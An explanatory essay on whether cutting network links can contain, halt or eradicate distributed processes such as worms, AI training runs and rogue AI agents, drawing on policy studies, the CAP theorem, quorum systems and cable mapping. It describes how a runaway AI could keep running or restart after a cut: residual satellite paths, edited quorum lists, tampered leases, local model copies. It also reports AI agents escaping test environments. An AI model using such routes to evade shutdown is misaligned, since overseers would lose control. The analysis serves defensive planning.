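# Stopping a distributed computing system by cutting its network links

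## Containing, halting and eradicating a distributed process

A distributed process is a computation that runs on several machines and can continue after losing some of them. Search engines, file-sharing networks, cryptocurrencies and much malicious software work this way. Each participating machine, or each copy of the program, is a node. Engineers spread a computation over many nodes mostly so that a fire or a broken disk at one site will not end it. This also makes the computation harder to stop on purpose, because no single machine can shut down the whole process.

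One proposal is to leave the machines alone and cut the network links between them. Nodes that cannot exchange data cannot share work, pass on instructions or copy the program to new machines. Network operators have used disconnection against malicious software for decades, and governments cut whole populations off from the internet for political reasons. The effect on a program with copies on both sides of the cut is less obvious, and depends a good deal on what the person ordering the cut means by "stop".

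### Where the question comes from

Worms and botnets posed this problem before the AI systems that have recently drawn attention to it. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and a botnet is a collection of hijacked computers that take orders from a remote operator. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, told the news agency AFP that to stop a worm, responders would have to interrupt every copy at the same time, "device by device by device". NDTV ran the AFP story as *Can We Shut Down AI?*

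The software does not have to be malicious, either. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled 8.5 million computers and led to 2,200 cancelled flights in the United States alone, according to Schneier on Security's *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (2025). Withdrawing the update protected machines that had not yet fetched it, but the others stayed broken until someone repaired them, often by hand.

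Since 2025, a number of policy studies, several of them from the American research institute RAND, have examined how to respond to AI systems outside anyone's control. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, treated this as a matter of emergency planning. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, reported on four runs of an exercise in which participants acted as a National Security Council committee responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered whether the United States could shut down the global internet. These studies often compare rogue AI with older malware. For example, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) responds to the question "why can't we just unplug it?"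 by arguing that an AI able to copy itself across the internet might be as hard to eradicate as a computer virus.

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and into other companies' systems. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu called the incidents warning shots in *AI models are escaping their cages*. By then, Lieu and a Republican colleague had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in Congress, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported. Nobody has the device that the bill's name suggests. "There's no single plug to pull," as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* put it, because large AI systems run across many computers.

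In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models independently code about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, and found that the system was not stopped in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 he retained. When a stop was possible but did not happen, the technical capacity to stop the system was mostly what was missing for agents (software that acts through tools rather than only producing text). Legal authority was more often missing for informational and economic harms.

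Most of these authors use the term "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as at least one general-purpose AI system running beyond the control of any person or institution, where regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), instead described systems with "no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses that wording. The difference matters if a government knows it could regain control of a runaway system by disconnecting a continent, at ruinous expense. This would count as loss of control under the newer wording but arguably not under the older one, since the government has a clear path to regaining control.

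Experts disagree widely about how likely such scenarios are, and some consider them implausible. The guidance below applies either way, since a responder would take most of the same steps against a worm in the same data centres.

### One message between two continents

Suppose a program has copies in two data centres, one in Frankfurt and one in northern Virginia, and the Frankfurt copy sends the Virginia copy a short list of results.

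The Frankfurt copy has its partner's name but needs a numerical internet address to reach it. Unless the machine already has that address, it looks up the name in the Domain Name System (DNS), a directory spread over many servers. Vermeer points out that an AI could keep navigating by numerical address even if DNS were down.

The machine then splits the message into packets, labels each with the Virginia address and sends them to the data centre's router. The data centre's network is an autonomous system, a network under one operator that announces to others which addresses it can reach. Each autonomous system learns routes from its neighbours through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), so none needs a map of the whole internet. The Virginia network announces its block of addresses to neighbouring networks, which add their own identifiers and pass the announcement on. After a few such steps,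 the announcement reaches Frankfurt with a list of the networks that lead to Virginia. The Frankfurt router often receives several such routes, so it can switch to another if the one it picked disappears.

The packets pass from the data centre's network to the next one at an internet exchange point, a building where many networks connect and exchange traffic. (Two networks can also connect privately.) Frankfurt has one of the world's busiest exchange points. A long-distance carrier takes the packets from there to the coast and into an undersea cable. Undersea cables carry more than 99 percent of the traffic between continents, according to a figure Vermeer cites, and Opderbeck (2026) stresses how few cables carry it. On the American side, the packets change networks again, perhaps at an exchange point in Ashburn, Virginia, and reach the second data centre well under a second after they were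 sent, where the receiving machine reassembles the message.

A region is a group of nodes that stays connected internally when someone cuts its links to the outside. It could be the Frankfurt data centre or the whole of Europe, depending on where the responder draws the line. A link is any channel that carries data between regions, including a submarine cable, a satellite path, a bank's private line or a disk in a courier's bag. A cut is the set of links that a responder disables to separate two regions. A partition is the state in which no message can pass between two groups of nodes.

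A cut is the action a responder takes, and a partition is the intended result. Any route that still works between the regions after the cut is a residual path, and there is no partition while one exists.

### Three meanings of "stop"

A responder ordered to stop the program in Frankfurt and Virginia could aim for any of three results. Containing a process means keeping it from spreading or acting beyond a region, though it may keep running inside. Halting it means making it stop computing. Eradicating it means removing every copy from which it could restart.

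Suppose the responder could cut every cable, satellite path and private line between Europe and North America in the same second, and no courier carried data across by plane. No one is likely to achieve this in practice, but it would completely contain the process across the Atlantic. The Frankfurt copy could no longer send results to Virginia, attack a machine there or plant a new copy there.

Both copies are still running, because each has its own processors, electricity and data, and the cut affected none of them. The one process has become two, which may diverge because they can no longer communicate. The Frankfurt copy can still reach every machine in Europe that it could reach before. Containment is always relative to a boundary, and a boundary down the middle of the Atlantic leaves a very large area on each side.

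To halt the program, the responder has to act on the machines themselves, for example by switching them off. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as relatively straightforward for an AI system confined to data centres, but much more difficult for one that has spread to personal computers, where it may not be feasible. Even after both data centres are switched off, the program's files remain on their disks, and a technician who restores the power or a routine that restarts failed jobs could start it again. Eradicating the program means finding and erasing every stored copy, including backups. Cutting the network links doesn't help with this and may hinder it, since a responder in Virginia can no longer log in to a machine in Frankfurt to erase the copies there.

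Whether a process must be contained, halted or eradicated depends on the harm it does. If a worm has infected one country, containment may protect all the others. If a program is emptying bank accounts overseas, containment stops the thefts for as long as it lasts. Containment does very little against a program that is damaging the power grid in its own region.

"Stop" is often used loosely, and several authors have tried to clarify it. Perez objects to the phrase "kill switch" partly because it presents stopping as a single act that turns a machine off, whereas a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it takes part in. They argue that when several instances run in different data centres, stopping one ends the wider activity only if the others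 depend on it or if someone can interrupt them too. *Artificial Id* (2026) makes the same distinction in discussing replication, arguing that once a system has copies, ending an instance is a different task from ending the process.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the scheme closest to the one here. It divides the response into containment and "threat neutralization", which correspond to the containment and eradication steps in the standard incident guide from NIST, the American standards institute. Gruetzemacher wants the threat eliminated before containment is relaxed, because a contained system may survive and may leave dormant clones behind. But his definition of containment is broader than the one used here. It covers attacks on data centres and power supplies as well as networks, so it includes measures that would halt the process outright. That definition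 is too coarse for judging a network cut, which may leave machines computing as much as before, whereas a power cut stops them.

In Vermeer's analysis, the stated objective of an internet shutdown is to hinder or eliminate a rogue AI's ability to replicate further and to coordinate its instances. These are containment aims, so even disconnecting the whole planet would not by itself guarantee a halt.

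Cutting a network link can halt some processes. Perez observes that a language model's output becomes an action only when an ordinary program carries it out, and that ordinary measures, including severing a connection, can stop that program. If the model runs in Frankfurt and the program that acts for it runs in Virginia, cutting the link between them stops the action, even though the model continues to produce text. Other processes halt because they need data from the other side of the cut before they can continue. The two copies in the example keep running because each has everything it needs on its own side.

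### Four claims to establish

Someone who orders a cut, or who has to judge afterwards whether one worked, needs to establish four things, in this order:

1. The known links are down.
2. No residual path remains.
3. The process has stopped.
4. The cut is what stopped it.

Each can be true while the next is false, and people slide easily from one to another.

Even confirming containment requires more than checking a routing monitor. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (2026) found that during Iran's nationwide shutdowns of 2026, the country's BGP announcements stayed in place while routers silently discarded the traffic. An observer who checked only the announcements would have thought Iran was online.

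Even if the responder has tested every link on the list and found them all dead, the list may be missing one. In the running example, a tenant of the Frankfurt data centre might have an unlisted satellite terminal on the roof. Severe shutdowns also tend to leave some connections working, by oversight or by design. From 28 February 2026, Iran was under what *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) calls an almost complete shutdown, with national connectivity at about 4 percent of its usual level. Nearly everyone in the country was cut off, but a process that needs to send only a few thousand characters an hour could use the remaining capacity if it could get access to it.

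The perfect Atlantic cut shows the difference between the second claim and the third, because it creates a true partition but leaves both copies computing. Virginia stops receiving messages from Frankfurt, just as it would if the Frankfurt copy had died. The lack of messages shows only that nothing is getting through, so someone has to look inside the Frankfurt region to learn whether the process there has stopped.

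If someone checks the Frankfurt copy and finds that it has stopped, the network cut may not be the cause. The copy may have filled its disk and crashed before the cut, it may have finished its job, or an engineer may have shut it down without telling anyone. How strongly the timing implicates the cut depends on the base rate, which is how often the process stops without intervention. If the program crashes every few days anyway, a crash during a week-long cut is weak evidence that the cut caused it.

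The four claims are listed in the order the work is done, but a later claim can be true even if an earlier one is false. For example, a process that must move huge volumes of data might stop because its main cable is cut, even though a low-bandwidth satellite path survives. The fourth claim would then be true even though the second was false. That success would be fragile, since a surviving copy in Virginia could use the satellite path to restart the one in Frankfurt.

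The decision about what to do next depends on the fourth claim, even though the process is dead either way. If a full disk stopped the process but a responder credits the cut, the responder will expect the same cut to work on the Virginia copy, whose disk has plenty of room.

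## Which processes stop when their links are cut

The copies in Frankfurt and Virginia survive a cut because neither depends on the other, but many distributed processes are less independent. Some exchange data several times a second and stall almost immediately when cut off, while others could lose contact for a month and continue unaffected.

### Processes that wait for every node, or for one

In a lockstep computation, every node waits for every other node before each step. Conventional training of a large language model works this way. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in a long series of small steps. Engineers put a copy of the model on each of many groups of chips and give each copy different text to process. At each step, the groups average their proposed adjustments, called gradients, so that all copies stay identical. If half the groups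 are in Virginia and half are in Frankfurt, cutting the link between them stalls both halves within one step, because neither can compute the average without the other's gradients.

The stall may be short. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, describes "elastic" versions of conventional training that detect missing chips and reconfigure themselves to continue with fewer. The team assumes this takes tens of seconds. If the software on both sides of a cut did this, the responder would have split one training run into two smaller ones. An operator could get the same result by restarting each half from its last saved state.

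Other processes depend on one node, a central controller that assigns tasks or holds the only authoritative copy of the data. Many early botnets, for example, received commands from a single server. After a cut, the nodes on the controller's side keep running. Those on the other side stop when they run out of assigned work, which could take seconds or weeks.

Losing contact with the controller can even cause extra computation. *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems* (Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from Hadoop MapReduce, a program for processing large datasets. A central manager assigns each job to a supervising node. If those two lose contact while both can still reach the worker machines, the supervisor finishes the job and delivers the result. Because the manager receives no messages from the supervisor, it starts a second one, which does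 the job again.

### The CAP theorem

Most large online services store shared data on many nodes, and their designers must choose how those nodes respond during a partition. Suppose a bank keeps its customers' balances in both Frankfurt and Virginia. If a customer withdraws money in Frankfurt during a partition and then asks the Virginia node for the balance, that node can either give the old, incorrect balance or refuse to answer.

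Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at Berkeley, conjectured in a talk in 2000 that no web service can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance together. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer’s Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved it two years later, and engineers now call the result the CAP theorem. It uses these definitions:

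- Consistency: all operations appear to happen one at a time, as if on a single machine. A read that begins after a write has finished must return the value written, or a later one.
- Availability: every request that reaches a working node eventually gets a response.
- Partition tolerance: the other two guarantees hold even if the network loses any number of messages.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some system has all three properties, its nodes are divided into two groups, G1 and G2, and the network loses every message between them. A stored value starts as v0. A client writes a new value, v1, to a node in G1, and by availability the write completes. Another client then asks a node in G2 for the value, and by availability that node must respond. No message about the write has reached G2, so the node returns v0, as it would correctly do if nobody had written anything. But the write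 finished before the read began, so consistency requires v1, which contradicts the assumption.

Gilbert and Lynch also show that giving each node a clock doesn't remove the problem, though it lets a node treat a message as lost when no reply comes within a time limit. Without a clock, a node can't tell a lost message from a slow one.

A responder who cuts the links imposes a partition, leaving only the choice between consistency and availability, so the common summary of the CAP theorem as "pick two of three" is a little misleading here. The system's designers made that choice long before the cut. If they preferred consistency, at least one side will refuse some requests, and if they preferred availability, both sides will keep answering, sometimes wrongly.

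Neither choice is a halt in the sense used here. "Unavailable" in the theorem means only that a request gets no response. A replica (one copy of the shared data) that refuses new work is still switched on, and its processors, its stored data and every other program on the same machine are intact. The theorem does not apply to computations that use no shared data.

### Counting replicas

Designers who prefer consistency often require a majority of the replicas, called a quorum, to accept an update before it takes effect. Two separate groups can't both contain a majority, so they can't make conflicting decisions.

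Suppose a system has five replicas, two in region A, two in region B and one in region C, and needs a majority of three to accept updates. If a responder cuts off A, its two replicas can no longer accept updates, but the three in B and C still can. If the responder separates all three regions from each other, updates stop everywhere because no region has three replicas.

If region A has three replicas and regions B and C have one each, isolating A stops B and C but leaves A running, because A has a majority by itself. Separating all three regions has the same result.

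A responder needs to know where the replicas are before choosing which links to cut. If the number of replicas is odd, a cut that divides the system into only two pieces always leaves a majority in one of them, so cutting the links across the Atlantic can't by itself stop the system on both sides. An even number can split equally, so four replicas with two on each side would stop accepting updates on both sides.

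Only software enforces the quorum rule. The two isolated replicas in A may hold nearly all the data, and someone who controls those machines could edit the membership list so that two replicas count as the whole system. Operators sometimes do this after a disaster, and a hostile program with the same access could do it too.

### Processes that carry on everywhere

Some designers keep the system available while links are cut and repair the differences between copies of the data later. *The network is reliable* cites Dynamo, a storage system whose designers at Amazon rejected traditional replicated databases because they could not handle partitions. Yahoo's PNUTS originally had one master copy of each data item, which its developers found too restrictive when the network split or servers failed.

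Some systems accept updates on both sides of a cut and merge them after reconnection. Work continues throughout the cut, but the two sides accumulate differences, some of which may conflict. Gilbert and Lynch describe a version with a time limit, in which nodes may return stale data while messages are being lost. Once the network has delivered every message for longer than a set time t, later operations must take account of all the earlier ones.

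Independent copies of a program, like those of most worms, don't communicate with each other, so no backlog builds up while the links are cut. Cutting the links can keep the copies from spreading across the cut, but all of them keep running.

### What partitions do to real systems

Deployed software often departs from its design when the network splits. Alquraan and colleagues studied 136 failures in 25 widely used systems, including databases, file systems and message queues. They took 88 from public bug trackers and 16 from Jepsen, a series of published tests, and found the other 32 with their own testing tool. They left out low-priority reports and any failure that a simple crash could also trigger. Their percentages therefore describe serious known bugs, not the chance that a partition will damage a particular system.

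About 80 percent of these failures were catastrophic, meaning that the system broke one of its guarantees or crashed, although the paper's own count by system gives 104 of 136, or about 76 percent. The most common result was data loss, at 27 percent. Crashes and hangs made up only 8 percent. There is therefore little reason to expect that a cut will stop a process by breaking it. Even among these failures, which were chosen for their severity, the software far more often kept running with wrong or missing data.

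Ninety percent of the failures gave users no warning, and 21 percent left damage that outlasted the partition. In the messaging system RabbitMQ, for example, a new node that couldn't reach the others formed its own cluster, and the two clusters stayed separate after the network recovered.

Leader election, in which replicas choose one among themselves to coordinate updates, was the weakest point. It was involved in 40 percent of the failures, and in more than half of those, two leaders were active at the same time. Typically, a partition isolated the leader, the majority elected another, and the old leader kept acting as leader for a while. In MongoDB and two other databases, the isolated leader could no longer change the data but still answered queries from its own copy. Some products, such as Hazelcast and VoltDB, are stricter and can pause the nodes on the minority side.

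Partial partitions, in which two groups of machines can't reach each other but both can reach a third, caused 29 percent of the failures. A responder could easily create one by cutting the cables between Frankfurt and Virginia and forgetting that both sites have links to São Paulo. In one MongoDB failure, two replicas lost contact with each other but could both still reach a third process that broke ties in elections. Leadership passed back and forth between the two replicas until the partition ended. Because MongoDB doesn't serve clients during an election, the database was often unavailable, so the incomplete cut disrupted it more than a complete one might have.

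### GitHub's 43 seconds

GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes a network partition with long-lasting consequences. GitHub is a service where programmers store and share code. At 22:52 UTC on October 21, 2018, during work to replace failing optical equipment, its main US East Coast data centre lost its connection to the company's East Coast network hub. Technicians restored the connection in 43 seconds.

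GitHub used a program called Orchestrator to decide which database servers should accept new data, and Orchestrator's nodes made decisions by majority. When the main data centre was cut off, the nodes on the West Coast and in an East Coast public cloud formed a majority without it and began assigning that role to West Coast servers. The East Coast databases had meanwhile accepted several seconds of data that never reached the West Coast. When the connection returned, GitHub's applications sent new data to the West Coast, so each coast soon held data that the other lacked.

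Engineers could not switch back without risking that data, but staying left applications on the East Coast too slow, because every database write had to cross the country. They paused some services, restored databases from backups and worked through a queue of more than five million notifications. Service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes. GitHub reported that it lost no user data, though one of its busiest database clusters had 954 unreplicated writes to reconcile.

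The partition itself stopped very little. Orchestrator selected new leaders, as configured. The long disruption came from the conflicting data and the engineers' decision to put protecting that data ahead of a fast recovery. An outside observer who saw a link fail and a large service falter for a day might have misjudged what cutting links does.

### Training an AI model at several sites

Conventional training is easy to interrupt because it sends data between chips every few hundred milliseconds. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced a method that needs an exchange only every few minutes. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a fixed number of steps, 500 in the main experiment, without contacting the others. It then works out how far its parameters have moved. If $\theta$ stands for the shared parameters at the start of the round and $\theta_i$ for those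 of site $i$ at the end, the $k$ sites compute the average change:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\theta - \theta_i)$$

An optimiser uses $\Delta$ to update the shared parameters, and every site starts the next round from the result. With eight sites, the model reached a perplexity of 15.02, against 15.30 for conventional training with the same time and computation. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The models were tiny by current standards, with 60 to 400 million parameters.

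Douillard and colleagues also simulated an unreliable network by discarding exchanges at random. A site that missed an exchange kept training from its own parameters. Even when each site had a 50 percent chance of missing each exchange, perplexity rose by only 2.1 percent.

A partition is harsher than this test because a site behind a cut misses every exchange until the link returns, and its copy of the model keeps drifting further from the others. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) warns that DiLoCo relies on successful exchanges to reset the disagreement between sites, and that ignoring failed ones risks instability. This is a problem for someone who wants a good final model, but it is less help to a responder trying to stop the training, because a site whose copy is drifting is still training.

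In the original DiLoCo, sites wait for each other at the end of each round. A responder could therefore stall them all within 500 steps by cutting links, unless someone has programmed the sites to skip missing partners.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a Google system that removes this wait. Each site, called a learner, trains continuously and exchanges pieces of the model in the background with a central program, the syncer. In most of the experiments, the syncer needed a response from only one learner to proceed, and it gave absent learners a weight of zero. The paper presents this design, in terms of the CAP theorem, as giving up identical parameters at every site so that training can continue through failures.

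The paper reports simulations of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, or roughly one failure every 26 seconds across the system. With eight learners, the system spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for elastic conventional training. The simulations covered broken chips, and the paper does not test a partition lasting days.

The published algorithm allows a fair guess at what would happen. Suppose the syncer is in Virginia and a responder cuts off Frankfurt. Virginia would continue without Frankfurt's contributions, and the Frankfurt learner would continue alone on its own share of the data. The learner's program is meant to stop when a step counter reaches a target, but the syncer updates that counter. If the algorithm is read literally, a learner that has lost the syncer would therefore train forever. A learner that reconnects after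 a long absence fetches a recent copy of the model from another site, so the joint run would lose most of what Frankfurt did alone.

Slowing the links is no substitute for cutting them, because some training methods need little bandwidth. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that in a simulation with eight data centres, conventional training needed 198 gigabits per second and the new method needed 0.84. Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

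A remaining link could have far less capacity than that and still be useful. The Google team found that compressing each exchanged number to 4 bits caused almost no loss of quality, although 2 bits did serious damage. At 4 bits, a full set of changes to a 5-billion-parameter model comes to 20 gigabits, which an overlooked satellite terminal sending 100 megabits per second could transmit in a little over three minutes. A trillion-parameter model would take about 11 hours, which is slow but might be tolerable for sites that otherwise have no contact.

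Researchers disagree about how good the resulting models are. According to the Google team, *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) found them worse than conventionally trained models, but the team's own comparison found almost no difference. A response plan that relies on the method working badly would be unwise.

Volunteers have since trained models this way over ordinary internet connections. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained by participants who could join and leave during the run. For an earlier 10-billion-parameter model, *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) cites an average of 8.3 minutes for each exchange and 38 minutes of processing, with at most 14 nodes. A process that routinely loses participants will not stop because a cut removes a few more.

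Such projects can still depend on a central service that their descriptions make easy to overlook. The same paper reports that participants in its own live system exchanged updates through Cloudflare R2, a commercial storage service. Blocking access to R2 would interrupt exchanges between all participants at once, wherever they were, although each machine could go on computing.

*Agora* (2026) describes a different system, which 330 contributors used to train an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days. The system splits the model into consecutive parts and places them on different machines. A region that holds only some of the parts can't train the model alone, so a cut could stop training entirely, at least until someone supplied the missing parts. If each region has a copy of every part, both sides of the cut could in principle continue.

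### Models that answer requests, and agents

A trained model usually runs on a group of chips inside one data centre. Cutting the data centre's outside links stops requests from outside, but the chips stay connected to each other and can still compute. For a chatbot with users elsewhere, useful work ends within seconds, though the model remains loaded in memory and can resume as soon as a request arrives. If a program in the same building is giving the model tasks, the work continues without a pause.

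An agent's model and the program that acts for it can run in different places, so the effect of a cut depends largely on where the model runs. If a thousand agents on a thousand computers all use one model in Virginia, cutting off Virginia stops all the agents in other regions at once, just as a cut isolates workers from a central controller. If each computer has its own copy of the model, no agent loses its model in the same cut. Some agents fall between these cases because they can switch to another company's model when they lose their usual one. Some agents will also get stuck because their next step needs a website or tool on the far side of the cut, while others will find something else to do.

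### Leases

Designers can make a process stop after it loses contact by giving it a lease, a permission to run that expires unless it is renewed over the network. Suppose a server in Virginia gives the Frankfurt copy a 24-hour lease and renews it every hour. If a responder cuts the link at noon, the last renewal happened between 11 and noon, so the Frankfurt copy should stop between 11 and noon the next day. No message has to cross the cut link, and the two clocks don't need to show the same time as long as they run at about the same rate. Responders in Virginia should allow extra time in case the Frankfurt clock runs slow, and they have to confirm separately that the copy has stopped.

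Databases use leases to deal with isolated leaders. A leader answers queries only while its lease lasts, and the other replicas wait for the lease to expire before electing a new leader.

The length of a lease is a compromise between keeping a process running through ordinary network faults and stopping it soon after a deliberate cut. Alquraan and colleagues cite studies in which partitions occurred in production networks as often as once a week and took from tens of minutes to hours to repair. A ten-minute lease would stop a process during many of these faults. With a 24-hour lease, the process would keep running through most of them, but it could also run for almost a day after a deliberate cut.

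A lease stops a process when cutting the link prevents the lease from being renewed. It fails if the server that renews it is on the same side of the cut as the process, or if a renewal gets through on a residual path. Renewals can be very small, so almost any remaining path can carry them. A remote kill switch, by contrast, needs a working link to deliver its command, so a responder who has a kill switch should use it before cutting anything.

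Many systems contain leases that nobody designed for emergencies. The passwords that cloud companies issue to programs often expire after some hours, and some software licences expire after days or weeks. A process that seems unaffected by a cut may stop much later because it cannot renew them.

A hostile program could delete a lease check enforced by its own software, so some proposals would build the check into AI chips. In a typical design, the chip runs at full speed only with a recent licence digitally signed by the issuer. The licence may expire on a set date or after a set amount of computation. A computation limit doesn't require a secure clock, but a chip with a large unused allowance could keep running long after its links are cut.

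*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists controls built into chips among the ways to restrict AI computing. It gives them the lowest of its three readiness grades, meaning that they had no working prototypes in 2025. It gives controls on whole data centres the highest grade.

One objection to chip licensing is that the chips already in use lack the licensing mechanism. Supporters can answer that new chips will soon outnumber them. The paper cites a 2025 forecast that computing power for AI would grow tenfold in two years, which would reduce the older stock to about a tenth of the total. But that tenth would still be a lot of computing power, and the share without the mechanism would fall that far only if manufacturers adopted it at the start of the growth. Personal computers would probably remain outside the scheme.

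The owner of a chip could also tamper with it, given time and the right tools. Regular inspections of data centres, which are ready to use according to the paper, would make this harder. Inspections would work better against a program that has secretly taken over someone's data centre than against an owner who is helping the program.

A failure at the licensing server, or an ordinary cable fault, could also unintentionally shut down a hospital's systems along with everyone else's. Longer leases and additional licensing servers would reduce this risk but make the scheme less effective in an emergency. A process with a 30-day lease can run for up to 30 days after the cut, and each additional server is another place where it might get a renewal.

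Critics may worry most about who issues the licences. The issuer could switch off the systems of a business rival or a foreign country, and a thief with the signing key could license anything. A partial remedy is to require signatures from several independent parties, but this raises the quorum problem again. If a licence needs three signatures out of five and three of the signers are inside the isolated region, the process there can keep renewing its licence. The paper acknowledges that such measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI, but argues that controlling a dangerous system after its release would require far more intrusive measures and might be impossible. That is a reasonable argument for preparing some control in advance, though it doesn't settle who should hold the keys.

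The table below assumes a complete cut, with nobody reconfiguring the system unless the last column mentions it.

| Type of process | What each side does after the cut | What could keep it going or restart it |
|---|---|---|
| Lockstep computation | Every side stalls within one step | Reconfiguring or restarting with the nodes on one side |
| Central controller | The controller's side continues; the other stops when it runs out of assigned work | A spare controller, or a long list of tasks |
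| Quorum system | A side with a majority of replicas continues; any other side refuses updates but stays switched on | Editing the membership list |
| Continue and merge later | Every side continues, and conflicts appear on reconnection | Nothing needed |
| Multi-site training without waiting | Each site continues with its own copy of the model | Nothing needed |
| Model split into parts across sites | A side that lacks any part stops training | A copy of the missing part |
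| Model served in one data centre | The model sits idle if its requests come from outside, and continues if they come from inside | A local source of tasks |
| Agents using a remote model | Agents cut off from the model stop | Another model on their own side |
| Independent copies | Every copy continues | Nothing needed |
| Process with an enforced lease | The side without the licence server stops when the lease expires | A renewal over a residual path, or tampering |

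## Finding every link between two regions

The outcomes in the table assume that the responder has cut every link, which requires knowing where every link is. Mathematicians worked out decades ago how to choose the smallest set of links to cut, but their methods need an accurate map, and no public map of the links between two large regions is accurate enough.

### Minimum cuts

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. On a network map, the points could be data centres, exchange points and landing stations (the buildings where undersea cables come ashore), and the lines are links. Each link has a capacity, the amount of data it can carry per second.

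A minimum cut is the smallest set of links whose removal leaves no route between two chosen points. Size can be measured by the number of links, their total capacity or the hours of work needed to cut them, depending on what the responder wants to minimize.

By Menger's theorem, from 1927, the smallest number of links that a responder must cut to separate two points equals the largest number of routes between them that share no link. The max-flow min-cut theorem, from the 1950s, is the equivalent for capacity. The greatest rate at which data can flow from one point to the other equals the smallest total capacity of any set of links whose removal separates them.

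The obvious half of Menger's theorem is that if three routes between two regions have no link in common, cutting two links leaves at least one route working. The less obvious half is that if there is no set of four such routes, cutting some three links will always separate the regions, however complicated the network is.

Suppose three separate routes join region A to region B, with capacities of 100, 100 and 40 gigabits per second, for a total of 240. To disconnect the regions, the responder must cut all three routes, but can cut each one wherever it is easiest to reach.

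Suppose someone in region A also has a satellite terminal that isn't on the map and can send 0.1 gigabits per second to region B. The same three cuts remove 240 of the 240.1 gigabits per second, or 99.96 percent of the capacity, but the terminal still connects the regions and can carry about a terabyte a day. The share of capacity removed is therefore a poor measure of whether a cut is complete.

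Adding a link to a graph never reduces the number of cuts needed. So if every link on the map is real, the true number of cuts is at least the number the responder calculates from the map.

The map also has to include detours. *How Many Submarine Cables Are There, Anyway?* (Burdette, 2026) counts 14 cable systems in service across the Atlantic, with 18 crossings because some systems cross more than once. Cutting all 18 would not separate Frankfurt from Virginia, since data could still travel east through Asia and across the Pacific. A minimum-cut calculation on a world map would account for such detours, and would probably show that the smallest set of links to cut is the one entering one of the two data centres, rather than the cables under the ocean.

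### Why the map is incomplete

A physical map of the internet shows cables and buildings, while a logical map shows which networks and routers pass data to each other. A responder needs both, and matching them is hard.

Two routes can look independent on the logical map, with no network or connection in common, and still run through the same trench. Sahoo and Acharya (2026), in *Disjoint in Name Only*, call this "illusory resilience". Their concern is the company that loses its main line and its backup to a single excavator, but the overlap could help a responder. If both of the 100-gigabit routes in the example share a trench, two physical cuts are enough instead of three. (Menger's theorem assumes separate links, and its equality can fail when several links share a trench, so the planning gets harder even if the digging gets easier.)

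A carrier may run a single connection over two cables, keeping one as a spare, so a responder who cuts only the cable on the list has not cut the link.

Ramanathan and Abdu Jyothi (2023), in *Nautilus*, tried to work out which connections run through which undersea cables. They started with more than 100 million traceroutes, which are lists of the routers that packets pass through on the way to their destination, and estimated where each router was. Services that locate internet addresses are often wrong. Most of them placed one Taiwanese router in the United States, and the researchers caught the error because the router's replies arrived sooner than light in a fibre could have made the trip from there.

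Researchers found at least one possible cable for 82 percent of the connections that definitely or possibly ran undersea. They narrowed only 54 percent of those matched connections to a single cable, so they identified one specific cable for fewer than half of the connections. In targeted tests, their top choice was the expected cable 77 percent of the time. They also asked more than a dozen large internet providers for the true routes. Two replied, and both refused because the data were too sensitive. A government might be able to compel providers to answer, but each one knows only some of the routes.

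Leasing also makes cable use hard to trace, because companies use capacity on cables they don't own, under arrangements that outsiders can't see. Wang (2025) gives this reason and adds that tunnelling, which wraps packets inside other packets, hides the physical path. The places where traffic seems to enter and leave a cable may also be far from the coast.

Much traffic never crosses a public exchange. Two companies with equipment in the same building can run a private line between them. At Namex in Rome and LINX in London, such private connections carry far more traffic than the exchanges' public equipment, according to *Peering market at a glance* (Luciani and Souter, 2026). The largest cloud companies also have extensive private long-distance networks, as the Internet Society's *Public Peering Remains Important in the Hyperscale Era* notes. Make Tech Easier quotes an estimate that content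 and cloud networks accounted for 75 percent of the international bandwidth in use in 2025. If one of these companies has its own line from Frankfurt to Virginia, the line is inside a single autonomous system, so other networks' routing tables don't show it.

The map also misses any unlisted satellite terminals, and satellites are a familiar backup for cables. When undersea cables near Taiwan broke, firms sent some of their traffic by satellite, according to Arena Magazine's *the miracle under the sea*.

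Even a mobile phone can link two regions. When a phone roams abroad, its home operator often carries its data back home over a private network before passing it to the internet. A modem in Frankfurt with an American SIM card might therefore reach Virginia by a route that the owners of the data centres in both places don't know about.

### Counting cables and exchange points

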